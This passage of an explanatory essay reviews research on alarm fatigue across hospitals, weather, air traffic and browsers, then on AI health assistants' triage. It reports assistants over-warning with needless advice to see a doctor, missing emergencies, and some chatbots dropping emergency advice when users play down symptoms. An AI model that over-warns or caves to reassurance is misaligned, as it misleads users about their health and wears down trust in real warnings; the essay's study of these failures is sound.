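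The false alarms in this experiment came from exaggerated forecasts, which stated a risk of 60% to 85% when the true risk was between 15% and 40%. People therefore had better grounds for distrust than users of an honest assistant with a low threshold, but their response fell only slightly. However, every forecast included a probability, which may have softened the effect, so false alarms could weaken a bare "see a doctor" more. If A's users were only 8% less likely than B's to heed a warning, A would still protect more people, because it does so at any gap below about 16%. The comparison is rough, since participants offered fewer points for protection, which is not the same as ignoring a warning.

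False alarms in the first three seasons still reduced payments in the tenth, about as much as more recent ones did, whereas the effect of misses faded. An assistant that later becomes more accurate may therefore be slow to win back its early users.

The results for misses are harder to reconcile. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found that people who had experienced misses paid slightly more even after a warning, perhaps because they had learned that the forecasts understated the risk. But the researchers also cite two earlier studies in which misses made people less willing to follow warnings.

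### When the adviser is an AI model

False alarms can make people lose faith in warnings only if people find out that the alarms were false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* suggests how much this matters.

This 2026 paper reports four experiments in which people repeatedly consulted an AI adviser. They learned to rely less on a bad adviser only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was just as persuasive as one that had always been right. The advisers argued for true and false claims rather than warning of dangers, but the same reasoning should apply to warnings.

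Most of the alarm experiments gave people prompt feedback, so they may overstate the cry-wolf effect for assistants. The woman with the sore calf finds out at the hospital whether she has a clot, but a tenant who has a clause struck out never learns whether the landlord would have used it. An assistant that warns too often about leases could therefore cost its users money for years without losing their trust, and its developer would see no drop in compliance that might reveal the problem.

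An AI adviser can also gain compliance by explaining how sure it is. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), the odds that people followed an AI helper were about 36% higher when it explained its confidence than when it gave only a decision. An increase of that size would raise compliance from 50% to about 58%, which would help A but leave it short of the 76% it needs. Greater compliance is harmful when the advice is wrong, so the explanation is useful only if the stated confidence is accurate.

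### Limits of short laboratory tasks

Most of these experiments lasted no more than an hour or two, and the British one took about 14 minutes and paid an average of £4.95. Nobody risked their health or savings. Fear might make people heed a warning they would ignore in a game, or several needless nights in hospital might make them far more inclined to ignore the next warning than losing a few points would.

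The alarms in these experiments also concerned the same danger each time. Someone who uses an assistant may ask about a rash in March, a lease in June and a text message in September. The experiments don't show whether a false alarm about the rash would make her doubt a warning about the message. If people judge an assistant separately on each subject, few will hear enough false alarms on any one subject to stop listening. If they judge it as a whole, overcautious medical advice could make them less likely to heed its warnings about fraud.

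Laboratory subjects also have to stay until the end of the experiment, but a user who is tired of false alarms can stop asking the assistant questions. It then can't warn her of anything, however reliable it has become, and the share of its warnings that users follow will rise because she is no longer counted.

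## What happened where warnings were deployed

Nurses, family doctors and air-traffic controllers work with alarms for years, and their mistakes can kill people, so their behaviour is in some ways better evidence than that of people playing a game for points. Records from their workplaces show that they often answer warnings late or not at all. Frequent false alarms may be the reason, but so may the number of warnings, or seeing the same one again after dealing with it.

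### Hospital monitors

Bedside monitors track signs such as heart rhythm and blood oxygen, and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but audible alarms still sounded 187 times a day at each bed, about once every eight minutes.

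Nurse researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the recorded signals and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose heartbeat registered too faintly in most of the electrodes' readings, produced 45% of the alarms. Even without that patient, at least 80% of the alarms must have been false. Many true alarms needed no response either. The monitors correctly detected 168 bursts of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, not counting one patient whose implanted device was already stopping them. Only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. The study covers a single hospital and did not measure how nurses responded.

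Bonafide and colleagues (2015) measured this in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* by filming 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Only 12.9% of alarms about a patient's condition called for action in intensive care, and only 1.0% did on the general ward. They timed how long a nurse took to look in on the child when a potentially critical alarm sounded with no staff in the room. The table shows the times from their statistical model.

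| Needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Response times on the ward were more uneven than the averages suggest. Nurses answered half of the alarms from the noisiest patients within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than for the quietest patients (9.8 minutes), but a quarter of the noisiest patients' alarms waited more than 57 minutes. The study included too few nurses for the researchers to adjust for how busy each nurse was or how sick the child was. A nurse also has good reason to respond slowly if she knows that a restless baby keeps disturbing a sensor.

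Bonafide's larger follow-up did not confirm the effect. It covered 38 nurses and 100 children over 551 hours, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms required action. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response times. Nurses reached the child in 1.2 minutes when the alarm signalled a lethal heart rhythm, and in 10.4 minutes otherwise. There could still be a cry-wolf effect, because with more than 99% of alarms needless, nurses had probably learned to discount most of them long before filming began, and two noisy hours may have changed little.

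Staff in Swedish emergency departments also paid attention to severity. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 396,011 alarms logged at three hospitals. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm within 11 seconds and a low-severity one within 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed the response to high-severity alarms by one second, while only about five extra slowed the response to low-severity ones by as much. Staff may confirm an alarm without helping the patient, so these times are weak evidence about care, but they suggest that people keep responding quickly to warnings they recognise as serious, even when alarms are frequent.

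The same problem occurs with wearable monitors outside intensive care. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that examined alerts. Of these, 30 reported negative effects, 14 reported positive effects and four reported both. In some hospitals, staff deliberately switched alarms off.

### Reminders and drug warnings

Software for prescribing and patient records warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations and reminds them of overdue tests. Earlier studies found that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) investigated why in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York, who received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug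 warnings. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with the acceptance rate falling 30% for each additional reminder. If adding reminders has that effect on an individual clinician, the number accepted would be highest at about three reminders per visit, and a fourth would lower it. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 per visit.

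About a quarter of reminders were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats. Even those who had accepted it overrode 52% of its repeats, perhaps because they had already dealt with the problem.

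Seeing more patients made no difference to acceptance, and new reminders showed little sign of losing their effect over time. Of six reminders introduced during the study, only one, for flu vaccination, peaked early and then declined, probably because patients who came later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But Ancker and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

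The study compares clinicians with one another, so doctors who got more reminders may also have had more complicated patients. Nobody reviewed whether the overrides were mistakes, and many probably were not. A low acceptance rate is therefore evidence that the software interrupts too much, but not necessarily that patients are harmed.

### Tornado warnings

In one five-year period, 74% of American tornado warnings were false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes since 1986 in areas with different false-alarm ratios to investigate whether frequent false alarms lead to more deaths. Simmons later told a newspaper that a tornado is more likely to kill people if it strikes an area with more false alarms than average.

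Counting deaths avoids the problem that people may not do what they say they would. But the data don't show whether the victims ignored a warning. Areas where tornadoes are hard to forecast might have both more false alarms and later or vaguer warnings. A statistical comparison can adjust only for measured differences.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found that among residents of the south-eastern United States, neither the false-alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether they took protective action. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

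If residents can't tell how often their warnings are false, the false-alarm ratio is unlikely to change most people's behaviour. Both findings can be true, since a small minority who stop listening could raise the number of deaths without much effect on a regional average. The disagreement matters because forecasters have changed their policy. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that their skill has not changed but they now wait for stronger evidence before warning. As a result, they issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. If Simmons and Sutter are right, this could save lives, but if false alarms do little to discourage people from responding, the extra misses will probably lead to more deaths.

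### Conflict alerts in air-traffic control

Air-traffic control software alerts the controller when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five American centres. Overall, 47% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and aircraft there came too close no more often than elsewhere.

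This may be because controllers were already watching the aircraft on the screen and could judge each alert against what they saw, much like the laboratory participants who could check an alarm before responding. The radar tracks show that controllers often began to redirect the aircraft before the alert appeared. But the study compared only five centres, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

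Other air-traffic systems have far more false alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at American en-route centres were nuisance alerts. Their estimate relied partly on how often controllers responded, so it may misclassify some true alerts that controllers wrongly ignored. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace over 11 months to be false. Controllers who tolerate a system that is wrong half the time might not tolerate one that is wrong 99% of the time.

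### Browser and email warnings

Security researchers worry about habituation, in which people see a warning so often that they stop noticing it. Browsers give this many chances to happen, because they warn about faulty security certificates as well as malicious websites, and many sites with faulty certificates are harmless. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt counted more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious pages, but 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 33% of Firefox's. The gap between the two browsers suggests that design matters as well as familiarity, although their users may also differ. The counts don't show how many of those clicks were mistakes.

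Measuring habituation requires following people over time, which researchers rarely do. *Cybersecurity Warnings as Safety-Relevant Learning Mechanisms* (Chiantera, Arciulo and Di Nocera, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of how people respond to security warnings. None tested whether the response lasted or carried over to new threats, and none clearly told participants whether they had responded correctly. The review searched only for studies that mentioned learning, training or education, so it omits much of the research on browser warnings.

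Within those limits, warnings that pointed to something specific in the situation helped most often. Of five studies that tested such warnings alone, four reported safer or more accurate behaviour and one had mixed results. Generic warnings had no significant effect in one study and made behaviour worse in another. Forcing people to stop and respond to a warning did not reliably help.

Adding explanations to warnings had mixed effects. In a study of phishing emails, which imitate trusted senders to steal information, explanations reduced clicks on dangerous links, especially when the warning appeared after the person had opened the email. But they took more mental effort to read and worked less well when the warning was false. In another study, security analysts made more accurate decisions when software recommendations came with a justification.

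### An AI second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Language models can give specific reasons for a warning, and a tool called AI Consult has used them to do this in clinics that Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. AI Consult sends the officers' notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and shows a green tick if the model finds no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but she can then leave her decision unchanged.

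*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda adjusted the tool's alert thresholds. In early tests, the tool raised too many red alerts about missing details of a patient's history. Penda judged these reasonable in principle but impractical in a busy clinic, so it made the rule more lenient. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because a clinician can't choose tests sensibly without them. It also stopped the tool from asking for tests the clinics didn't have. Engineers fixed a programming error that had made each acknowledgement of a red alert trigger another check, which could raise a further alert.

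The researchers compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. But at first clinicians often left alerts unresolved. In both groups, 35 to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert (for the comparison group, the software recorded alerts without showing them). Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among those who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who didn't.

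The colours were a useful but rough guide to the quality of care. The table shows how often reviewing physicians found an error, by the last colour the tool assigned.

| Final colour | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

Reviewers judged that a third of the treatment plans with a green tick still contained an error. Some of these may be disputes about good practice, since two physicians who reviewed the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they felt no better.

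*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Expert reviewers did judge that clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and made better treatment plans. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in outcomes, because treatment so rarely fails in primary care.

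The trial also examined how clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts. Experts rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in 28.4% of cases, so bad advice can't explain most of the resistance.

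But advice can be safe and appropriate without being needed, as when a clinician is advised to listen to a child's heart and it turns out to be healthy. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told the reporters that she finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time, and that the rest are less useful but seldom wrong. She also credits it with catching a heart defect in a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and recommended checking his heart. The expert ratings don't show how many alerts were as useful as that one.

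### Sepsis alerts and permission prompts

A warning system that predicts poorly can raise many false alarms and still miss most real cases. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used model from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model flagged 18% of patients, but only 12% of those flagged had sepsis, and it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

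A different threshold would not have solved the problem. The odds of an alert were only about 2.4 times as high for patients with sepsis as for the rest, compared with about 45 times for the imaginary assistants A and B. Raising the threshold would have meant missing even more cases, and lowering it would have caused many more false alarms. With the Kenyan tool, by contrast, experts thought the advice was good, but clinicians followed only part of it.

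Coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer, raise a similar problem for software developers. Many ask permission before running a command or changing a file. The prompt acts as a warning, and approving it means going ahead anyway. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these prompts.

The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are fatigued, though it is often taken as a sign of it. Users who judged every action correctly would approve 93% of them if 93% were harmless. If users approve out of habit, the 7% they reject may have little to do with which actions are dangerous. To tell the difference, a developer would have to compare approval rates for harmless and dangerous actions, and check whether users get worse at telling them apart after hundreds of prompts.

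### Volume, unreliability and repetition

People use "alarm fatigue" for at least three problems that need different remedies: too many alerts, too small a share of useful ones, and repetition. Suppose a doctor gets 100 alerts a week, of which 20 are useful. If the hospital removes 50 alerts at random, she is interrupted less, but still only about one in five is useful. If it instead replaces 30 useless alerts with useful ones, half are worth reading, but she is interrupted just as often. If 40 of the 100 repeat something she has already considered, the hospital can show each message once without changing the threshold for any danger.

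The field studies rarely separate the effects of alarm volume, false alarms and repetition. Bonafide and colleagues counted needless alarms, so a nurse whose patient's monitor went off often was exposed to more alarms, more false alarms and more repetition at once. Ancker and colleagues separated volume from repetition, but they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they could not check more than a million alerts by hand. Their results could mean that doctors grew tired of seeing the same message, or that they correctly judged it was no longer informative.

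The best evidence that the volume of warnings matters is that acceptance fell with each extra reminder per visit, although volume seems to have little effect on responses to severe alarms in Sweden. Unreliability has a clear effect in the laboratory, but a 47% false-alert rate did no visible harm among controllers who could see the aircraft for themselves. The low compliance in Kenya shows that clinicians may not follow even sound advice. They may lack time, and Penda found that they were uncomfortable going back on a plan they had just explained to the patient.

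### What carries over to an assistant

Volume is the least likely of the three to be a problem for an assistant that people consult when they choose. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for some other purpose. The woman with the sore calf is waiting for an answer about her leg, so a warning about it doesn't interrupt her. Coding agents don't have this advantage, because their prompts interrupt work that the user has already delegated. Even an assistant she chose to consult can overload her within a single reply. If it lists six possible dangers, the other five draw her attention away from the clot, much as the rest of the list draws attention away from a vaccine reminder.

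Repeated alerts are also a problem for AI assistants, though in a different form. An assistant that ends nearly every medical answer with advice to see a professional is in effect showing the same alert each time, even if it varies the wording. It may also repeat a warning that the user has already acted on. Someone who asks weekly about a long-term condition doesn't need to hear each time that her medicine can interact with alcohol. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can leave out what she already knows and say what has changed. This reduces false alarms without adding misses, as long as the assistant still repeats the warning when her circumstances change.

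The problem of unreliability carries over most directly to an assistant, because a well-written warning can be just as wrong as a beep. But a written warning can also give a reason, which the user may be able to check. On the Philadelphia wards, the text message sent to a nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so she had to walk to the room to learn more. An assistant can quote the lease clause that prompted its warning, and the tenant can then read the clause, much as a controller looks at the radar.

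Giving a reason for a warning can also make a false alarm more persuasive. A doctor who overrides a drug warning often knows something about the patient that isn't in the software. In the New York study, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept drug warnings, possibly because they had less training in pharmacology. Most people who ask an assistant about a medicine know less than doctors or nurse practitioners, so they may follow warnings that a doctor would rightly dismiss. Low compliance among professionals is therefore a poor guide to how the public will respond.

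An assistant that speaks only when asked spares its users many needless warnings, but it can't warn them about a danger they never thought to mention. The first version of AI Consult gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in about 60% of visits. Penda made the next version check every visit automatically, and so had to worry about alert fatigue. Njeri thought the boy with the heart defect had a cold, so she might not have asked for a second opinion.

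## Do present assistants miss dangers or over-warn?

The error rates of Assistants A and B in the earlier comparison were invented. Researchers have measured both kinds of error in real assistants, mainly by giving them written medical cases and comparing their advice with doctors' judgments. The best-known test found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health missed about half of emergencies and was too cautious about most minor complaints, but both figures are easy to misread. Later tests suggest that most assistants are too quick to recommend seeing a doctor, and that some are also slow to call a case an emergency.

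### The test of ChatGPT Health

About 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health within weeks of its launch in January 2026, according to company figures cited in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Two days after the launch, Ramaswamy and colleagues began the test reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and pulse. They gave the assistant each of the 60 versions 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether the patient repeated someone else's opinion of the symptoms.

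In each of the 960 responses, the assistant had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three doctors had already decided which answers were right. They accepted only one level for half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half. The table covers the vignettes with one right answer.

| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
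| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The assistant seems both to miss dangers and to over-warn, but errors in the first and last rows can go only one way, because advice can't be too relaxed for a patient who should stay at home or too urgent for one who should be in hospital. Looking at two decisions separately is more informative, since each level of advice has its own threshold.

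ChatGPT Health leaned strongly toward alarm in its advice on whether to see a doctor at all, but away from alarm in its advice on whether to go to the emergency department. It recommended a doctor in 65% of the responses where home care was right, and failed to recommend one in at most 3% of those where a doctor was needed. However, it missed 52% of emergencies, while sending roughly 8.5% of the other patients to the emergency department needlessly.

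When the assistant raised false alarms about minor complaints, it usually recommended a scheduled appointment and never the emergency department. Most of these false alarms came from missing information. The assistant over-triaged 95% of minor cases when it saw only the symptoms, and 34% when it also saw the findings. For a sore throat, for example, it recommended seeing a doctor in 13 of 16 responses without test results, and in none with a negative strep test. A doctor who couldn't examine the throat might also have suggested a test.

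The 52% figure for emergencies comes from only four vignettes. Two describe an asthma attack that an inhaler had only partly relieved, and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each vignette had 16 variants, and the assistant missed the emergency in 33 of the 64 responses. Asthma accounted for 28 of those misses. The assistant often identified the warning signs but then discounted them, for instance because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

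A referee for the journal objected that the variants made the test look larger than it was, since most of them hardly changed the advice. After an earlier round of review, Ramaswamy and colleagues had added four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the assistant got all 128 responses right. Counting these, it missed 33 of 192, or 17%. The miss rate therefore depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers choose. The test is better evidence that the assistant is weak at judging conditions that are dangerous because they are getting worse.

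One borderline vignette in the paper's supplement closely resembles the earlier example of the woman with the sore calf. The patient has one swollen calf after long-haul travel, and the doctors accepted either a visit within 24–48 hours or the emergency department as correct. Across the vignettes with these two accepted answers, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent one 73% of the time. These choices don't count as errors, but they fit the assistant's tendency not to declare an emergency.

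### Reassurance and crisis messages

Other people's opinions also influenced the assistant. In borderline cases, its advice shifted in 13.3% of responses when the patient repeated someone else's view, such as a friend's remark that the problem was nothing serious, compared with 3.3% when the patient did not. After adjustment for differences between cases, the odds ratio was 11.7, with a plausible range from 3.7 to 36.6.

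Ramaswamy and colleagues present this as the effect of family or friends playing down symptoms, but some of the remarks were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were toward less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the doctors accepted. In clear cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, the assistant under-triaged 13.4% with a remark and 17.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance. So opinions can sway the assistant in close cases, but this is weak evidence that reassurance makes it miss dangers.

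Reassurance from a user may have more effect when the user persists. Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026), in *SIM-UT*, had a language model play patients in conversations with three WhatsApp health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya. The chatbots first recognised the emergencies, but then withdrew their advice when the patient made light of the symptoms without adding new medical facts. One agreed that a child with an ear infection, a bad headache and sensitivity to light could wait until morning, although these can be signs of meningitis. The lead researchers work for a company that tests chatbots, and they stress examples like this one over how often the chatbots backed down.

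ChatGPT Health has a separate safeguard, a banner that directs people at risk of suicide to a helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with seven patients who had suicidal thoughts, each in two versions with 16 variants. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who named a method (17%) and 25 of 128 responses to those who did not (20%). One of the researchers said the alerts were inverted relative to risk, but the gap is too small, and seven patients too few, to establish that.

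The evidence that the banner was erratic is much stronger. For one patient who named a suicide method, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none when the message also included normal blood tests, which do not measure suicide risk. Other assistants also handle such cases poorly. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in eight and the Chinese assistant Doubao in four.

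### How the answer format changes the result

The researchers' prompt told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message, pick one letter from A to D, and choose even if it would normally ask a question. Few people ask a chatbot for help this way. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this mattered by giving one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in four formats. Two language models then converted the free-text answers to the four-level scale.

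| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged | All advice within the accepted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter with explanation | 17% | 82% |
| Original | Free text | 35% | 81% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% | 79% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 21% | 84% |

The emergency column covers the same four vignettes as the 52% figure. Every failure in patient-style free text was a recommendation to see a doctor the same day, which the judges scored as "within 24–48 hours" because the scale has no same-day level. The answers to the diabetic patient without test results told him to check his blood sugar and ketones at once, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers said to seek more urgent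 care depending on something the patient should check or report. Scoring such a plan as a miss ignores what would happen if the patient followed it.

The answer format can also shift the result in the opposite direction. For an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote themselves, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recommended emergency care in 0 to 24% of answers when they had to pick a lettered option, and in every answer when they could write freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

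This is a strong argument against treating 52% as the rate at which AI models miss emergencies, but a weaker defence of ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test because OpenAI didn't offer it in their region. On the original vignettes, the original format produced the fewest misses, so forcing the model to answer with a letter doesn't by itself explain why ChatGPT Health missed so many emergencies. The variants may explain some of those misses. ChatGPT Health missed one case in four on the one variant of each emergency that the other models were tested on. When the researchers tried all 16 variants of the two symptom-only emergencies, GPT-5.2 sent every patient to hospital but Claude Opus 4.6 sent only half.

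Each format required a fresh answer, so the experiment also can't show whether the models' advice changed between formats or similar advice received different scores. The models did badly on the case of the asthma patient without test results in all four formats. But they may not have missed a danger there, because the doctor who audited the answers disagreed with the original researchers' view that the patient needed an emergency department.

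### From good answers to good decisions

A conditional plan protects a patient only if she understands and follows it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people use a model's advice. They gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios from a set of ten and asked them what might be wrong and what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

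The models did much better alone than with users. Given the full scenario, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversations with participants, they named one about 69% of the time, and those participants named one in fewer than 35% of their final answers, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care 56% of the time, while people using them did so at most 44% of the time, no better than the control group.

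The first loss occurred because people left out information the models needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. In seven of these, the user supplied more symptoms later. The models also responded inconsistently to similar messages. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in almost the same words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

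The second loss occurred because people couldn't tell which of the model's suggestions were right. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Participants' own lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%. An assistant that mentions the real danger among several unlikely ones may still leave the user unwarned.

Participants in every group tended to think the scenarios were less urgent than the doctors did. A miss rate measured on complete, well-written cases therefore probably understates how often real users would fail to get help in time. However, the participants were not ill, and the models are now old. A newer model that asks better questions might recover some of the missing information, but this needs testing with real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the results were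 better and predicted the human results poorly, which is also a reason for caution about tests such as SIM-UT.

### Newer models

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) measured both errors at two thresholds in 11 models. The researchers gave each model 269 patient messages and classified each free-text reply as a request for more information or a recommendation of self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. The table shows results for five of the models when given no special instructions.

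| Model | Urgent cases missed | Urgent care advised needlessly | Any needed care missed | Any care advised needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.9% | 26.6% | 12.3% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 18.3% | 23.3% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 10.1% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 37.3% | 5.5% | 23.3% | 44.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 2.8% | 78.8% | 6.5% |

GPT-5.4 Mini tends to recommend urgent care too often and Gemini Pro too rarely, but they distinguish urgent cases from others about equally well. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the odds of an urgent recommendation were about 44 times as high for urgent cases as for others; with Gemini Pro, they were about 43 times as high. The models seem to differ mainly in their threshold for warning. Gemini Pro made 52 fewer needless urgent recommendations than GPT-5.4 Mini but missed 20 more urgent cases. These figures are rough because the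 test included only 51 urgent messages.

About one message in five was urgent, which is probably far more than an assistant normally sees. If only 2% were urgent and GPT-5.5's error rates stayed the same, about 9% of its urgent recommendations would be justified.

For most models, the most common false alarm was advice to see a doctor when the patient didn't need one or hadn't yet said enough. Nine of the 11 gave such advice in 31 to 64% of these cases. Many of the errors occurred because the models didn't ask questions. They asked for more information in only 19% of the cases where that was the right response. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found the same problem in conversations, although even weak models reliably recognised obvious emergencies.

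A one-line instruction can greatly change how readily a model recommends care. When Hua and colleagues told the models to be brief, safe and action-oriented, Claude Opus 4.7 missed needed care in 4.8% of cases, down from 28.8%, but recommended care needlessly in 48.0%, up from 34.1%. A test of one version of an assistant may therefore be a poor guide to another product built on the same model.

The benchmark has weaknesses. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and also classified the replies, though human reviewers checked samples of its classifications and mostly agreed. A length limit may have affected 14% of the replies models gave without special instructions, which would penalise models that put their recommendation last.

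In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing problems to the consumer versions of three assistants in July 2026. Lung specialists rated the free-text replies without knowing which assistant had written them. When advice was conditional, they scored only the part that applied to the symptoms in the question. The last column leaves out the third of the questions that described emergencies, because advice can't be too urgent for an emergency.

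| Assistant | Emergencies under-triaged | Other questions over-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 | 22% | 11% |

ChatGPT missed emergencies and over-warned equally often, while the other two assistants missed emergencies more often than they over-warned. These results weaken the case that scoring alone explains the misses in free text. However, they are based on single replies, because the researchers never answered the assistants' questions.

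Models released since then may do better. In *ELICITED* (2026), which tests triage through conversation, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less likely than several open-weight models to rate a patient's urgency multiple levels too low. Their stated confidence was also lower when they made the worst of these errors, so a developer could use low confidence as a signal to ask another question or involve a person.

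### Which error is established

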